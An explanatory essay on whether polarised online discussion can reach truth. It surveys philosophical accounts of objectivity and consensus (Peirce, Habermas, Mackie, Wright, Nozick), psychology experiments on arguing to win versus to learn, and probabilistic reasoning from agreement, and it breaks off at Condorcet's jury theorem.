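# Can polarised online discussion reach truth? Agreement, experiment and objectivity

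## What it would mean for a discussion to reach truth

Philosophers and social scientists both study whether people who disagree can reach the truth by arguing. In philosophy, the question belongs to social epistemology, which studies how people gain knowledge from and with one another. Social scientists compare what groups believe before and after talking, and build mathematical models of how opinions spread. Much of the discussion that interests them now takes place online, often between strangers from opposed political camps.

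People hope discussion will bring them closer to the truth because no one person has all the relevant evidence, and others catch mistakes that a person has missed. In *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* (2022), the philosopher Endre Begby observes that one would therefore expect public exchange to moderate people's views, but that decades of work in social psychology have documented people becoming more entrenched after discussion. Neither outcome settles whether anybody has come closer to the truth, since how moderate a view is doesn't determine whether it is correct.

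### Being true and being accepted

Whether a claim is true does not depend on how many people accept it. In the early twentieth century the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, which he called N-rays. Several of his colleagues reported observing the rays too, and French physicists widely accepted the theory, but the rays did not exist. Early in the same century geologists rejected continental drift, which was correct. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, cites both episodes as reminders that scientists sometimes accept false theories and reject true ones.

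In 1893 the German logician Gottlob Frege argued that truth is distinct in principle from agreement. He was replying to Benno Erdmann, a fellow logician who had identified truth with general consensus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007), Frege held that psychology can describe the conditions under which people take a judgement to be true, but that these are not the conditions under which it is true. He called the laws of truth "boundary stones set in an eternal foundation", which human thought can overflow but cannot move. Some philosophers still defend a refined version of Erdmann's view, that agreement under ideal conditions makes a claim true.

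In the full sense, a discussion reaches truth when its participants end up believing the right answer and would have believed something else had the answer been different. Philosophers say that a process tracks the truth if its result would have been different had the facts been different. Ending a dispute doesn't guarantee a right answer. A group could end every dispute by declaring its highest-ranking member correct, an example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, but it would then be right exactly as often as that member. A group can also reach the right answer by a process that doesn't track the truth. Two camps that toss a coin over yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time, but the coin would have fallen the same way whatever the facts were.

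### Three senses of "objective"

People often defend a claim by calling it objective, but they can mean quite different things by the word. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, the philosopher Heather Douglas distinguishes eight senses and argues that none reduces to another. Three broad senses are enough for questions about discussion.

A fact is objective when it does not depend on anyone's mind. Mountains exist whether or not anybody sees them, and a room that feels hot to one visitor and cold to another has a single temperature. The philosopher Thomas Nagel used the phrase "view from nowhere" for a conception of the world that does not depend on any observer's perspective. Science is unlikely to provide such a view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but there can be facts for people to be right or wrong about even if it never does.

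A question about somebody's mind can be a factual question. In *Searle vs Lawson*, the American philosopher John Searle notes that pains, tickles and itches exist only insofar as a subject experiences them. He separates this point from the difference between matters of fact, such as that Rembrandt was born in 1606, and matters of opinion, such as that Rembrandt was the greatest painter who ever lived. Whether Anna has a headache depends on her experience, but not on the opinions of other people arguing about it. So an objective question is one whose answer does not depend on what the people discussing it think or feel.

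A claim is objective in another sense when anyone can check it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objectivity*, two people disagree about whether the weather is chilly or pleasant, but both will read 20°C on a working thermometer. Douglas describes several ways of checking. Investigators can ask competent observers separately and see whether they agree, or have them argue until they find the source of their disagreement. One person can also check a result by using different methods, as when a birdwatcher identifies a species by its colouring and then by its song. Douglas leaves complete independence from human minds off her list because nobody yet has a way to tell whether a piece of knowledge has it. Observers who agree may still be wrong, because they may share an illusion or values that lead them all to overlook the same thing.

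Finally, a procedure is objective when it is impartial. Stephen John points out in *Objectivity in Science* that people want a judge to be objective in this sense, whereas they want a journalist to be objective so that they learn what is actually happening. Douglas's example of an impartial procedure is a multiple-choice exam, which yields the same score whoever marks it. Values still affect the exam, since somebody chose the topics and the pass mark. An impartial procedure can also produce a false result, as when a fair trial convicts an innocent defendant. An online moderator who applies the same rules to both camps is objective in this sense, even if the posts that stay up are false.

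A question can have an answer that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, even if nobody can check it. For example, the number of fish in the North Sea at noon yesterday was either odd or even, but nobody can find out which.

### Majority, consensus and unanimity

Consensus is general agreement on a claim within a stated group, however it came about. Two scientists can disagree, but it would be odd to say they had reached a scientific consensus, because the term applies to larger groups. A consensus can also include some dissent. Dellsén, in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, treats a split of 51 to 49 per cent as a mere majority and reserves "unanimity" for complete agreement. He finds no single correct cut-off for consensus between the two, because the amount of agreement people require varies with the context.

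The best-known figure comes from climate science. In a 2013 count by Cook and colleagues, which Dellsén cites, 97.1 per cent of the abstracts that took a position on whether human activity contributes to global warming endorsed the claim that it does, 1.9 per cent rejected it and 1.0 per cent were explicitly uncertain. This is a consensus, though not a unanimous one. The percentages are of abstracts, not of scientists.

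An expert consensus is agreement among people with the relevant competence. It can exist while the wider public is evenly split or mostly believes the opposite. Much therefore depends on who belongs to the group. Douglas describes a tension in choosing its members. Without some standard of competence, the participants cannot have a useful discussion, but a very strict standard leaves a group of similar people whose shared bias may go unnoticed.

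Members of a group can also agree on a claim in different ways. They may believe it, or they may only accept it, which in Dellsén's usage means treating it as true for some purpose, such as making predictions, even if they privately think it speculative. They may have reached that position by examining evidence, by trusting colleagues, or for reasons unrelated to evidence. All of these count as consensus under the definition, so a consensus does not by itself show that the claim is true.

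### Three kinds of polarisation

Belief polarisation occurs when people move further apart on a claim after seeing the same evidence or talking to each other. Begby observes that climate sceptics do not typically become less entrenched when they learn that the overwhelming majority of climate scientists disagree with them. This persistence alone is not polarisation, but the sceptics and their opponents would polarise if each side grew surer of its view after an exchange with the other.

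Group polarisation needs only one like-minded group, which ends its discussion with a more extreme view than it began with. *The Law of Group Polarization*, by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999), gives the example of opponents of the minimum wage, who are likely to oppose it more strongly after talking to each other. His *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* (2002) describes a group of French citizens who became more critical of the United States and its intentions over economic aid after discussing the subject. Authors use these labels differently. Begby applies "belief polarisation" both to like-minded groups and to exchanges between opponents, while the philosopher Robert Talisse uses it for what Sunstein calls group polarisation, according to Boston Review's *Polarization or Propaganda*.

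Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust between camps, which can grow even while their views on policy move closer together. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual measure, a survey question on which Americans rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party rose from about 23 points in 1978 to about 41 in 2016, mainly because ratings of the other party fell.

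Belief polarisation and group polarisation are changes in what people believe, so they can move people towards or away from the truth. If one camp grows surer of "yes" and the other surer of "no" on a yes-or-no question of fact, one of them has moved away from the truth. A like-minded group that becomes more confident moves towards the truth only if it was right to begin with. Affective polarisation is a growing dislike of the other camp. Dislike is neither true nor false, but it can affect what people come to believe, because someone who distrusts the other camp may dismiss good evidence from it.

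### What is particular to online discussion

These divisions predate online platforms. In *Rethinking the Post-Truth Polarisation Narrative*, the philosophers Ashton and Cruft argue that public debate always contained deep disagreement, much of it unacknowledged, and that one of social media's main effects was to make it visible. Their argument is philosophical and leaves open whether platforms also change how people argue. Online discussion certainly differs from the small groups that researchers traditionally studied.

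A court picks its jurors, who hear the same evidence and each have a vote. Sunstein notes that, unlike groups of Republicans or Democrats, jurors have no salient identity in common. By contrast, participants in an online thread select themselves. Someone with no strong view on fishing is unlikely to join an argument about it, so the people who do join are seldom a cross-section of the public. Readers can also often see from a flag or slogan in a profile which side a comment comes from before they have considered its content. Sunstein quotes the psychologist Patricia Wallace, who thought it plausible that internet-like settings would produce strong group polarisation where members feel a group identity.

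Platforms also let readers reward some replies over others. On Reddit, a site made up of topic-based forums, readers vote comments up or down, and the votes help determine which comments appear first. A vote can mean that the reader thinks a comment is accurate, but it can just as well express loyalty or amusement. Most visitors never comment, so someone who sees forty comments on one side and two on the other has learned what the most active and best-rewarded commenters think, which may differ from what most visitors think.

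Consensus is hard to identify online because it is defined relative to a stated group, and a thread has no fixed membership. Apparent agreement may mean that people changed their minds, that one camp left, or that the ranking pushed that camp's comments out of sight.

### Three example questions

The distinctions are easier to apply to particular disputes, such as whether unemployment rose under a given government. Statistical offices usually count people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and are looking for it. The figures therefore depend on minds in one respect, since a person without a job counts only if she is seeking one, but they do not depend on the wishes of people quarrelling about the government's record. *Objectivity in the social sciences* (2008), a post on the philosophy of social science blog Understanding Society, draws a similar distinction for social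 science generally, separating the thesis that social facts are independent of the investigator's theories from the thesis that they are independent of the participants' states of consciousness. Two people who disagree about unemployment can look up the published figures. They may still argue over which months to compare, and over the separate question of whether the government caused the change.

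Another dispute is whether fish feel pain. Here, too, the answer does not depend on the people discussing it, even though, by Searle's distinction, a fish's pain, if there is any, exists only as the fish experiences it. The answer is hard to check because a fish cannot describe what it feels. Researchers have to infer its experience from its behaviour and nervous system, and they can disagree about how far such evidence supports the inference. A thread could reach complete agreement about fish pain without anyone having found a test that would have exposed a mistake.

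The remaining dispute is whether it is wrong to eat fish, which is a question of value. Facts about pain are relevant but don't settle it, since someone can grant that fish suffer and still think it permissible to eat them. Whether the question is objective is also disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three main positions. Objectivists hold that a moral statement describes the act itself, so "eating fish is wrong" would be true or false much as a statement about the sun's mass is. Subjectivists hold that it describes the attitudes of the speaker or of a whole culture. Non-cognitivists hold that it expresses a feeling, as wincing does, and doesn't describe anything.

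Asking whether polarised online discussion can reach truth raises two questions: whether discussion leads people to correct beliefs, and whether their agreement, when they reach it, shows that there was something to be correct about. Answering one leaves the other open. A forum can agree on the wrong unemployment figure although a right one exists. And if everyone came to agree that eating fish is wrong, argument might have uncovered a moral fact, or people's feelings about fish might have changed together.

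## Does agreement make a claim true, and does disagreement show that nothing is?

People often treat a question as settled if everyone agrees on it, and they may decide that it has no right answer if the disagreement never ends. Philosophers have defended careful versions of both inferences. The constitutive view is that agreement, usually under ideal conditions, makes a claim true. This is stronger than the evidential view, on which agreement is only a sign of truth.

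Part of the constitutive view's appeal comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people can know things only as they appear to human observers. If he was right, nobody can check a judgement against things as they are in themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how one might then conclude that universal agreement about appearances is all that "objective" can sensibly mean. But this inference moves from a limit on what people can know to a claim about what truth is. People can grasp the idea of a world beyond their experience even if they can know nothing about it. Defenders of the constitutive view therefore need an argument about truth itself.

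### Peirce's fated opinion

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American logician and scientist who founded the philosophical school of pragmatism, offered one with four steps in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878).

1. The meaning of a concept consists entirely in the practical effects we conceive its object to have. To call a thing hard, for example, is to say that many other substances will not scratch it.
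2. The only effect of real things is to cause belief, since every sensation enters consciousness as a belief. To explain "real", one must therefore explain how true beliefs differ from false ones.
3. People who investigate a question scientifically may start with opposed opinions, but if they continue for long enough they arrive at the same one.
4. A true belief is therefore the one on which investigators would finally settle, and the real is whatever that belief represents.

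In Peirce's words, the truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example was the speed of light. One investigator uses the transits of Venus, another the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others the laboratory methods of the French physicists Fizeau and Foucault. Their results may differ at first, but they converge as each investigator improves his method.

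Peirce thought that "a force outside of themselves" carried the investigators to their conclusion, so that their agreement resulted from experience. Two camps in an online thread who compromise because they are tired have also agreed, but not in the sense Peirce meant. He had little patience with disputes that experience did not constrain. He complained that medieval philosophers each seized an unoccupied position and came out from it to fight the others, and that for Peter Abelard, a famous twelfth-century debater, the truth was "simply his particular stronghold".

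However, the appeal to an outside force creates a difficulty for the argument. The obvious reason the measurements converge is that light has a definite speed and each method responds to it. If the speed explains the agreement, it is hard to see how the speed could consist in the agreement. Peirce answered that reality is independent of what any person, or any finite number of people, may think about it, though not necessarily of thought in general. On his account, reality still depends on where investigation would end if it went on long enough.

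This answer lets Peirce meet the objection that people can be forced to agree. In *The Fixation of Belief*, he had described a "method of authority", in which an institution teaches approved doctrines, keeps people ignorant of the alternatives and terrifies dissenters into silence. He observed that massacre had proved very effective at settling opinion in a country. On his view, such agreement does not make the doctrine true, because free investigation would not have led to it. Even if everyone accepted an arbitrary claim until humans died out, a later species with a talent for inquiry would have to come to the true opinion.

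A philosopher who ties truth to the agreement of actual people cannot give this reply. Richard Rorty once described truth as "what our peers will, ceteris paribus, let us get away with saying". Taken literally, this implies that a falsehood could become true if our peers were too frightened to object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), Rorty admitted that the phrase was provocative and sometimes denied that he was offering a theory of truth at all.

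Facts that have left no trace are harder for Peirce to account for. Investigators will never find out whether the North Sea held an odd or an even number of fish at noon yesterday, so they would not finally settle on either answer. Peirce raised the objection himself, citing forgotten events and the lost books of the ancients. He replied that nobody should assume that any question is beyond investigation. He pointed out that a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what distant stars are made of, and that nobody can say what another ten thousand years of science would bring.

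In *Of Hopes and Hinges*, Klemick finds this reply too weak. He borrows an example from the philosopher Cheryl Misak, the exact number of times Winston Churchill sneezed in 1945. We can't rule out recovering any particular lost fact, but if truth consists in what inquirers would finally believe, as Peirce holds, inquiry would have to recover all of them, and there is no reason to expect that.

By 1901 Peirce had weakened his claim, writing that an inquirer is logically entitled to hope, but not to believe, that she can find an answer to her question. He compared her to a card player who can save the game only if the cards lie in a certain way, and who therefore plays as if they do. The player's need is not evidence that the cards lie that way. Peirce likewise noted that if he had written cheques for 500 dollars, he might badly need that sum in the bank, but the need had never affected his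 balance.

In 1905 Peirce added that if opinion on some question would never settle, however favourable the circumstances, then the question has no true answer. Klemick takes this as a sign that Peirce was stating what truth is. Other scholars, such as Christopher Hookway, think he was only describing what people commit themselves to when they call something true, which leaves room for truths that nobody will discover. On Klemick's reading of Peirce, truth is final agreement, so permanent disagreement means that there is no truth to find. But Peirce was talking about disagreement that would survive unlimited inquiry in good conditions, and no actual dispute, online or elsewhere, has gone on long enough to meet that condition.

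### Habermas's ideal conversation

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) based his account of truth on the fairness of a discussion, rather than on the long run of science as Peirce had. His argument in the 1973 essay "Wahrheitstheorien" ("Theories of Truth") goes roughly as follows.

1. Someone who asserts a statement claims that it is true, and takes on a duty to defend it if others challenge her.
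2. She cannot defend it by holding it up against the world, since any observation she reports is one more statement that others can question. She has to give reasons.
3. She has made good her claim when her reasons bring the others to agree.
4. People also agree because of threats, deception or unequal standing, so agreement counts only if nothing but the better argument produced it.
5. A statement is therefore true if everyone who could join the discussion would agree to it in an "ideal speech situation", where such pressures are absent.

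According to the Marxism Research Network, Habermas needed the ideal speech situation because, once someone has challenged a claim, people cannot otherwise tell a true consensus from a false one. The lecture notes *Habermas’ consensus theory of truth* list equal chances to take part and to offer interpretations and justifications among its conditions. Habermas had earlier seen a similar ideal in the salons of eighteenth-century Europe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes this earlier ideal as inclusive critical discussion, free of social and economic pressures, among people who treat each other as equals.

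Coerced unanimity is no problem for this theory, since its conditions exclude it. Lost facts remain a problem, because a fair conversation about yesterday's fish would end with everyone admitting ignorance. Participants in a fair conversation can also share a mistake. Most of the French physicists who accepted N-rays were not giving in to threats, and equal speaking time would not have exposed their error. Confidence in the rays collapsed after the American physicist Robert Wood secretly removed an essential prism from the apparatus in a darkened laboratory in 1904 and the observers still reported seeing the effect.

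A defender can strengthen the conditions by requiring that the participants also have all the relevant evidence and reason competently. But evidence is relevant to a claim when it bears on whether the claim is true, and competent reasoning tends to preserve truth, so the account of truth now contains the notion it was supposed to explain. The defender might avoid this circularity by listing procedures, such as repeating every experiment in ten laboratories, without mentioning truth. But nothing in the list rules out that everyone could follow those procedures and still accept a false claim.

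In the early 1980s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam held that a true claim is one that people would be justified in asserting under ideal conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he changed his mind in the mid-1990s partly because he saw no way to tell what the ideal conditions are or whether they are met. To tell, people would have to step outside every human theory, which he thought impossible, or rely on their current theory, which is circular.

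Habermas also retreated from an agreement-based account of truth, a change that Galán Vélez (2014), in *Verdad pragmática y verdad consensual en Habermas*, dates to his book *Truth and Justification*, published in German in 1999. New arguments can take away the justification for a claim that everyone had good reason to accept, but they cannot make a true claim stop being true, so truth and justification must differ. Ueda (2020), in *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth*, interprets his later position as resting on reliabilism, the view that knowledge comes from reliable ways of forming beliefs and does not require that the believer can justify them. Habermas kept an agreement-based account of morality, on which a norm is right if those affected by it could accept it in an ideal discussion. This account has difficulty with the question of whether to eat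 fish, because fish are affected but cannot take part in the discussion.

Scholars of politics still defend looser versions of the constitutive view. Coleman (2018), in *The elusiveness of political truth*, argues that official statistics help to construct the political reality they appear to describe. He wants citizens to form political judgements together by taking up one another's perspectives, and he blames the "post-truth" mood partly on treating political truth as objective. He accepts that plain factual claims can be wrong, such as the claim that Britain paid the European Union £350 million a week, which ignored the rebate. His case is strongest for questions about what facts mean to the people they affect, but it doesn't extend to the facts themselves. Officials could have defined unemployment differently, but under any given definition, agreement does not determine how many people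 are unemployed.

People who argue usually assume that something other than agreement is at stake. The philosopher Huw Price has pointed out that without a notion of truth, speakers could criticise one another only for being insincere or for lacking evidence by their own standards. Two sincere people with good grounds would then have no reason to resolve their disagreement. With a notion of truth, each takes the disagreement as a sign that at least one of them is mistaken. The question is whether they are always right to infer this.

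### Mackie's argument from disagreement

The best-known argument that they are not always right is J. L. Mackie's argument about morality in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977).

1. Moral codes vary between societies, between periods, and between groups within one society.
2. Disagreement alone does not show that a subject lacks objective facts. Historians and biologists disagree as well, but they do so because they draw speculative conclusions from inadequate evidence.
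3. Moral disagreements mostly have a different origin. People approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society. They did not adopt monogamy because they had noticed that it was right.
4. Differences in ways of life therefore explain the variety of moral codes better than the supposition that most societies have perceived objective values in a badly distorted way.
5. So there are probably no objective values.

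Mackie inferred the best explanation of a pattern, which is a much better argument than simply inferring from "people disagree" that "there is no answer". Geologists disagreed for decades about continental drift, although the continents were moving all along. The simple inference also undermines itself, because philosophers disagree about whether values are objective, so there would be no fact about that either. If two people hold contradictory beliefs about a consistent world, the natural conclusion is that at least one of them is wrong.

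Critics of Mackie usually dispute his third step. Some moral disagreements rest on different evidence, as when one person has read that fish suffer and another has read that they do not. Others involve self-interest. A trawler owner has an income to protect, and many defenders of slavery profited from it while holding false beliefs about the people they enslaved. Still others come from faulty reasoning, as when people condemn in a stranger what they excuse in themselves. Even careful people with the same evidence can disagree if they began with different assumptions. If causes like these account for most moral disagreement, it looks more like disagreement in history or biology than Mackie allowed.

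He anticipated a related reply, that all societies share some basic principles and merely apply them in different circumstances. He answered that many moral judgements come from immediate reactions, not from applying a principle. The dispute depends on how much moral disagreement would remain if everyone had the same facts, no stake in the outcome and consistent views, which nobody has tested. Until someone does, each side in a moral disagreement needs independent evidence of the error or bias it attributes to the other. An angler who calls vegetarians sentimental only because they disagree with him has assumed that he is right.

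### Cognitive command

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), the British philosopher Crispin Wright turned this line of thought into a test, starting from an analogy with cameras. If two cameras point at the same scene and produce different pictures, the light, the conditions or one of the cameras must have differed. If opinions about a subject represent facts, the same should hold when people disagree about it.

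Wright says that a subject has cognitive command when we can know a priori, without investigating the particular dispute, that any difference of opinion within it involves at least one of three shortcomings. The first is divergent input, where the parties rely on different information, so that one of them is ignorant or misinformed. The second is unsuitable conditions, such as distraction, which lead someone to overlook data or reason badly. The third is malfunction, such as prejudice or dogma in weighing the evidence. He exempts differences that arise because the disputed statement or the standards for accepting it are vague, or because one person wants more evidence than another before believing anything.

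Whether unemployment rose under a given government passes this test. If two people use the same official definition and the same months, and one says that unemployment rose while the other says that it fell, we know before hearing their arguments that one of them has used the wrong table, misread the right one, or let loyalty override the figures. If one counts from the election and the other from the first budget, their disagreement comes from the vagueness of "under the government", which Wright exempts.

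Fish pain is less straightforward. Two biologists may know the same things about the nerves and behaviour of fish, and one may be convinced while the other is waiting for better evidence. Wright's exemption for different thresholds of evidence covers them. If both are certain of opposite answers, on evidence too thin to support either, then both have overreached. So unless "pain" turns out to be too vague a word to apply to fish, the question plausibly has cognitive command, even though nobody can yet say which biologist is right.

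The contested case is whether it is wrong to eat fish. Suppose two friends agree on every fact about fish, fishing and nutrition, have no stake in the matter and reason consistently, but only one of them thinks that eating fish is wrong. For the question to have cognitive command, we would have to know in advance that one of them has a shortcoming of the kind Wright lists. An objectivist may reply that one friend is insensitive to a moral reason. But the objectivist then has to explain what this insensitivity is, apart from reaching the wrong verdict, or she has only restated her belief that there is a right one.

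The test does not depend on how much disagreement there is. People could argue about unemployment forever, and the subject would still have cognitive command. Even if everyone liked sugar, whether its sweetness is delicious would still depend on their tastes. Wright thought that a subject without cognitive command could still have truths. He suggested that truth in some subjects may amount to what he called superassertibility, meaning that people can justify a claim and some justification for it would survive any amount of further scrutiny and information. This is close to Peirce's idea, but Wright did not offer it as an account of truth on every subject.

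### Disagreement without a mistake

Taste is the usual example of a subject without cognitive command. In *The Tribalism of Truth*, Fisher, Knobe and colleagues (2018) imagine two friends, Mary and Susan, who argue about several things in one day. Mary says, correctly, that the cube root of 2,197 is 13, and Susan says 14. An onlooker who can't do the sum still knows that they cannot both be right. At lunch Mary finds vegetable cream cheese tasty and Susan finds it disgusting, and neither seems to be mistaken. When they later argue about abortion, onlookers differ over whether that dispute is more like the one about the cube root or the one about cream cheese.

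Philosophers call the cream cheese case a faultless disagreement. As the German philosopher Max Kölbel defines it, one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. This is puzzling, because if the two beliefs contradict each other, one of them should be false. One solution is that Mary means "tasty to me" and Susan means "not tasty to me". Both are then right, but they no longer disagree, and it is odd for Susan to begin her answer with "no". Relativists hold that the women dispute a single claim, which is true by Mary's standard of taste and false by Susan's. Others say that the clash is between likes and dislikes and involves no beliefs.

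Whichever account is correct, how long a disagreement has lasted does not show that it is faultless. Somebody has to show that neither side has missed anything. This is easy when people disagree about whether cream cheese tastes good, and hard when they disagree about abortion, where the two sides also dispute facts and definitions.

### Parfit's hope and Nozick's invariance

The British philosopher Derek Parfit believed in objective moral truths and took the threat from disagreement seriously. In *On What Matters* (2011) he argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories lead to the same principles, as if their supporters had been climbing one mountain from different sides. More broadly, he claimed that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, had carefully thought through the arguments and were free of distorting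 influences. He conceded that if this were false, it would be hard to maintain that people can recognise moral truths.

Parfit's claim has to meet the same requirement as Habermas's ideal conditions. If a "distorting influence" is anything that leads a person away from the moral truth, then convergence follows almost by definition. The claim has content only if one can identify the distortions in some other way, for instance as self-interest or fatigue. Even then, convergence would not be conclusive evidence of moral truth. People might converge because they share a nature that makes them care about similar things, and Mackie could accept that.

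The American philosopher Robert Nozick explained why agreement and objectivity often go together without defining either as the other. In *Invariances* (2001) he proposed that an objective fact is one that stays the same under a suitable range of transformations, such as changes of observer, position or method. He took physics as his model. In special relativity, observers in relative motion measure different times and distances between the same two events. Suppose one observer finds two events 5 seconds and 3 light-seconds apart, a light-second being the distance light travels in a second. A second observer, moving from the first event towards the second at three-fifths of the speed of light, finds them 4 seconds apart and in the same place. But the square of the time minus the square of the distance is the same for both, since 5² − 3² = 16 and 4² − 0² = 16. This quantity, the spacetime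 interval, is more objective in Nozick's sense than either the time or the distance.

Agreement is a by-product of invariance. Observers who measure the interval properly will report the same value because it doesn't change with the observer. But people may also agree because they share a standpoint, as a thousand members of one camp largely do, so agreement alone doesn't establish invariance. The difficulty in Nozick's proposal is deciding which transformations matter. The claim that eating fish is wrong does not survive a change from a vegetarian's values to an angler's, but an objectivist will say that swapping one set of values for another is like replacing a good camera with a broken one. Nozick thought that people discover the right transformations as their theories improve, as physicists had done, and that objectivity comes in degrees.

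### Arguing to win and arguing to learn

Psychologists have studied when ordinary people think that a question has one right answer. In work by Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley, summarised by the philosopher James Beebe, participants rated ethical claims as almost as objective as scientific ones, and rated an ethical claim as more objective when they thought that others agreed with it. So people do seem to infer objectivity from consensus. *Folk Moral Relativism*, by Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, reports six studies in which participants gave objectivist answers about people from their own culture, but increasingly relativist ones about people from more distant cultures.

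The way people argue also affects their answers. In *The influence of social interaction on intuitions of objectivity and subjectivity*, Fisher, Knobe and colleagues recruited 130 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paired those with opposed views on topics such as abortion and gun rights. Each pair held three four-minute arguments in a private chat room. The researchers told some pairs that the exchange was highly competitive and their task was to outperform the other person. They told the rest that it was highly cooperative and their task was to learn as much as they could. After each argument, participants privately rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that at least one side must be wrong, given people's opposite views on the issue.

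Those who argued to learn gave lower ratings. The researchers then repeated the comparison with people who wrote essays for an exchange that never took place, so that nothing an opponent said could explain the result. They also changed the question to ask directly whether there was an objectively true answer, and in another version promised that the ratings would be anonymous. The table gives the average ratings from Fisher and colleagues. The effect size is the gap between the averages, measured in standard deviations.

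| What participants did | Number | Told to win | Told to learn | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued in a live chat | 130 | 4.24 | 3.39 | 0.50 |
| Wrote essays for an expected exchange | 213 | 4.76 | 4.33 | 0.30 |
| Wrote essays, reworded question | 250 | 5.33 | 4.85 | 0.32 |
| Wrote essays, anonymous ratings | 250 | 4.65 | 4.08 | 0.38 |

The gaps are modest but consistent. The live chat figure is the least secure, because the analysis appears to treat participants as independent, although people who talked to each other may have influenced each other's ratings. The essay experiments avoid this problem. In the first, people told to win were no more confident in their own position than people told to learn (6.02 against 6.09), so the instruction seems to have changed their view of the question without making them surer of their answer. Taking the opponent's perspective did not explain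 the result either. In a separate experiment with 199 people, the average rating was 4.48 among those who had to answer questions as their opponent would and 4.47 among those who answered for themselves.

Another 100 people rated the same topics without discussion and averaged 4.44, close to the 4.24 of those who argued to win in the chat room and well above the 3.39 of those who argued to learn. Arguing to learn therefore lowered people's belief in a single right answer, while arguing to win left it about where it had been. In their later magazine article, Fisher and colleagues write that the more people argue to win, the more they will feel that there is one correct answer, but this comparison does not show that arguing to win strengthens that belief. People may already think of heated topics competitively. Topics that people expected to argue about fiercely tended to get higher ratings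 without discussion, but the correlation of 0.58 is based on only ten topics.

The instructions changed the ratings, but they could not have changed whether a question such as "Should abortion be legal?" has an objective answer. Someone who leaves a friendly discussion feeling that there is no right answer, or a hostile one feeling that there must be, has therefore learned little about the question from that feeling.

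Fisher and colleagues do not conclude that people should always argue to learn. They mention debates with climate sceptics, where some would say that a cooperative exchange makes an extreme position seem more credible than its evidence warrants. Their participants discussed controversial policies, so the experiments do not show whether a cooperative discussion would also weaken people's belief that questions about the climate have correct answers.

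## When agreement is evidence of truth

Someone can reject the constitutive view and still treat agreement as evidence. If a traveller asks two strangers when the last bus leaves and both say 22.47, she will be surer of the time than if she had asked only one. Their agreement does not make the bus leave at 22.47, but they are unlikely to have made the same mistake. The evidential view is based on this reasoning, and the strength of the evidence depends on how the two strangers came to agree.

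### The argument from unlikely coincidence

The traveller's reasoning runs as follows.

1. Each stranger has a reasonable chance of knowing the right time.
2. Their errors are independent, which means that, given the facts, one stranger's error does not make the other's more likely.
3. There are many wrong times and only one right one, and people who are mistaken scatter across the wrong ones.
4. Before they answered, no particular time was much likelier than the others.
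5. So two strangers who are both wrong will usually name different times, while two who are both right must name the same one. If they name the same time, they are probably right.

To see how probable this is, suppose that two independent witnesses each pick the right answer with probability r, from n answers that were equally likely beforehand. Both are right with probability r². Both are wrong with probability (1−r)², and in that case the second names the same wrong answer as the first with probability 1/(n−1), since n−1 answers are wrong. If they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore

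r² / (r² + (1−r)²/(n−1)).

If two people answer independently, each with a probability r = 0.6 of being right, and there are 11 possible answers, an answer they agree on is correct with a probability of about 0.96. With only two possible answers the probability falls to about 0.69, because two people who are both wrong about a yes-or-no question must agree. If two people in a thread both say that unemployment rose, their agreement is therefore weak evidence, but if they have separately looked up the rate and both report 5.3 per cent, their agreement is much harder to explain by error.

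Agreement raises the probability that an answer is right above r only when r is greater than 1/n, that is, when each witness does better than a random guess. Witnesses who are usually wrong can meet this condition. If each is right only 20 per cent of the time and there are 11 possible answers, a shared answer has a 38 per cent chance of being right.

These figures fall quickly when a premise fails. If everyone who errs picks the same wrong answer, having 11 possible answers is no better than having two, and 0.96 drops back to 0.69. If a yes-or-no claim had only a one-in-ten chance of being true beforehand, two witnesses with r = 0.6 who both endorse it raise its probability to just 0.2. If the second of two witnesses choosing among 11 answers repeats the first one's answer half of the time, and otherwise judges for herself, their shared answer is right with probability 0.70. If she always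 repeats it, her agreement adds no evidence and the probability is 0.60.

The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, discusses Alvin Goldman's condition that one person's agreement with another counts as evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Followers who believe whatever a guru tells them would agree with him either way, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. But someone who hears a claim from another person does add evidence if she thinks it over and would have rejected it had she found a flaw.

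People can also make the same mistake without copying anyone, because they share a loyalty. Suppose a government's supporters have a 90 per cent chance of saying that unemployment fell when it did, and a 50 per cent chance of saying so when it rose. For its opponents, the chances are 50 per cent and 10 per cent. If a rise and a fall were equally likely beforehand, two supporters who agree that unemployment fell have a 76 per cent chance of being right, while a supporter and an opponent who agree that it fell have a 90 per cent chance. Cross-camp agreement, meaning agreement among people who usually disagree with each other, is therefore better evidence than agreement within the camp that welcomes the conclusion, because the opponent has conceded something her side would rather deny.

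### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet applied similar reasoning to whole groups. He considered people who choose between two answers by majority vote, one of which is correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, state his two premises:

- **Independence:** the voters have independent probabilities of voting for the correct answer.
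- **Competence:** each voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.

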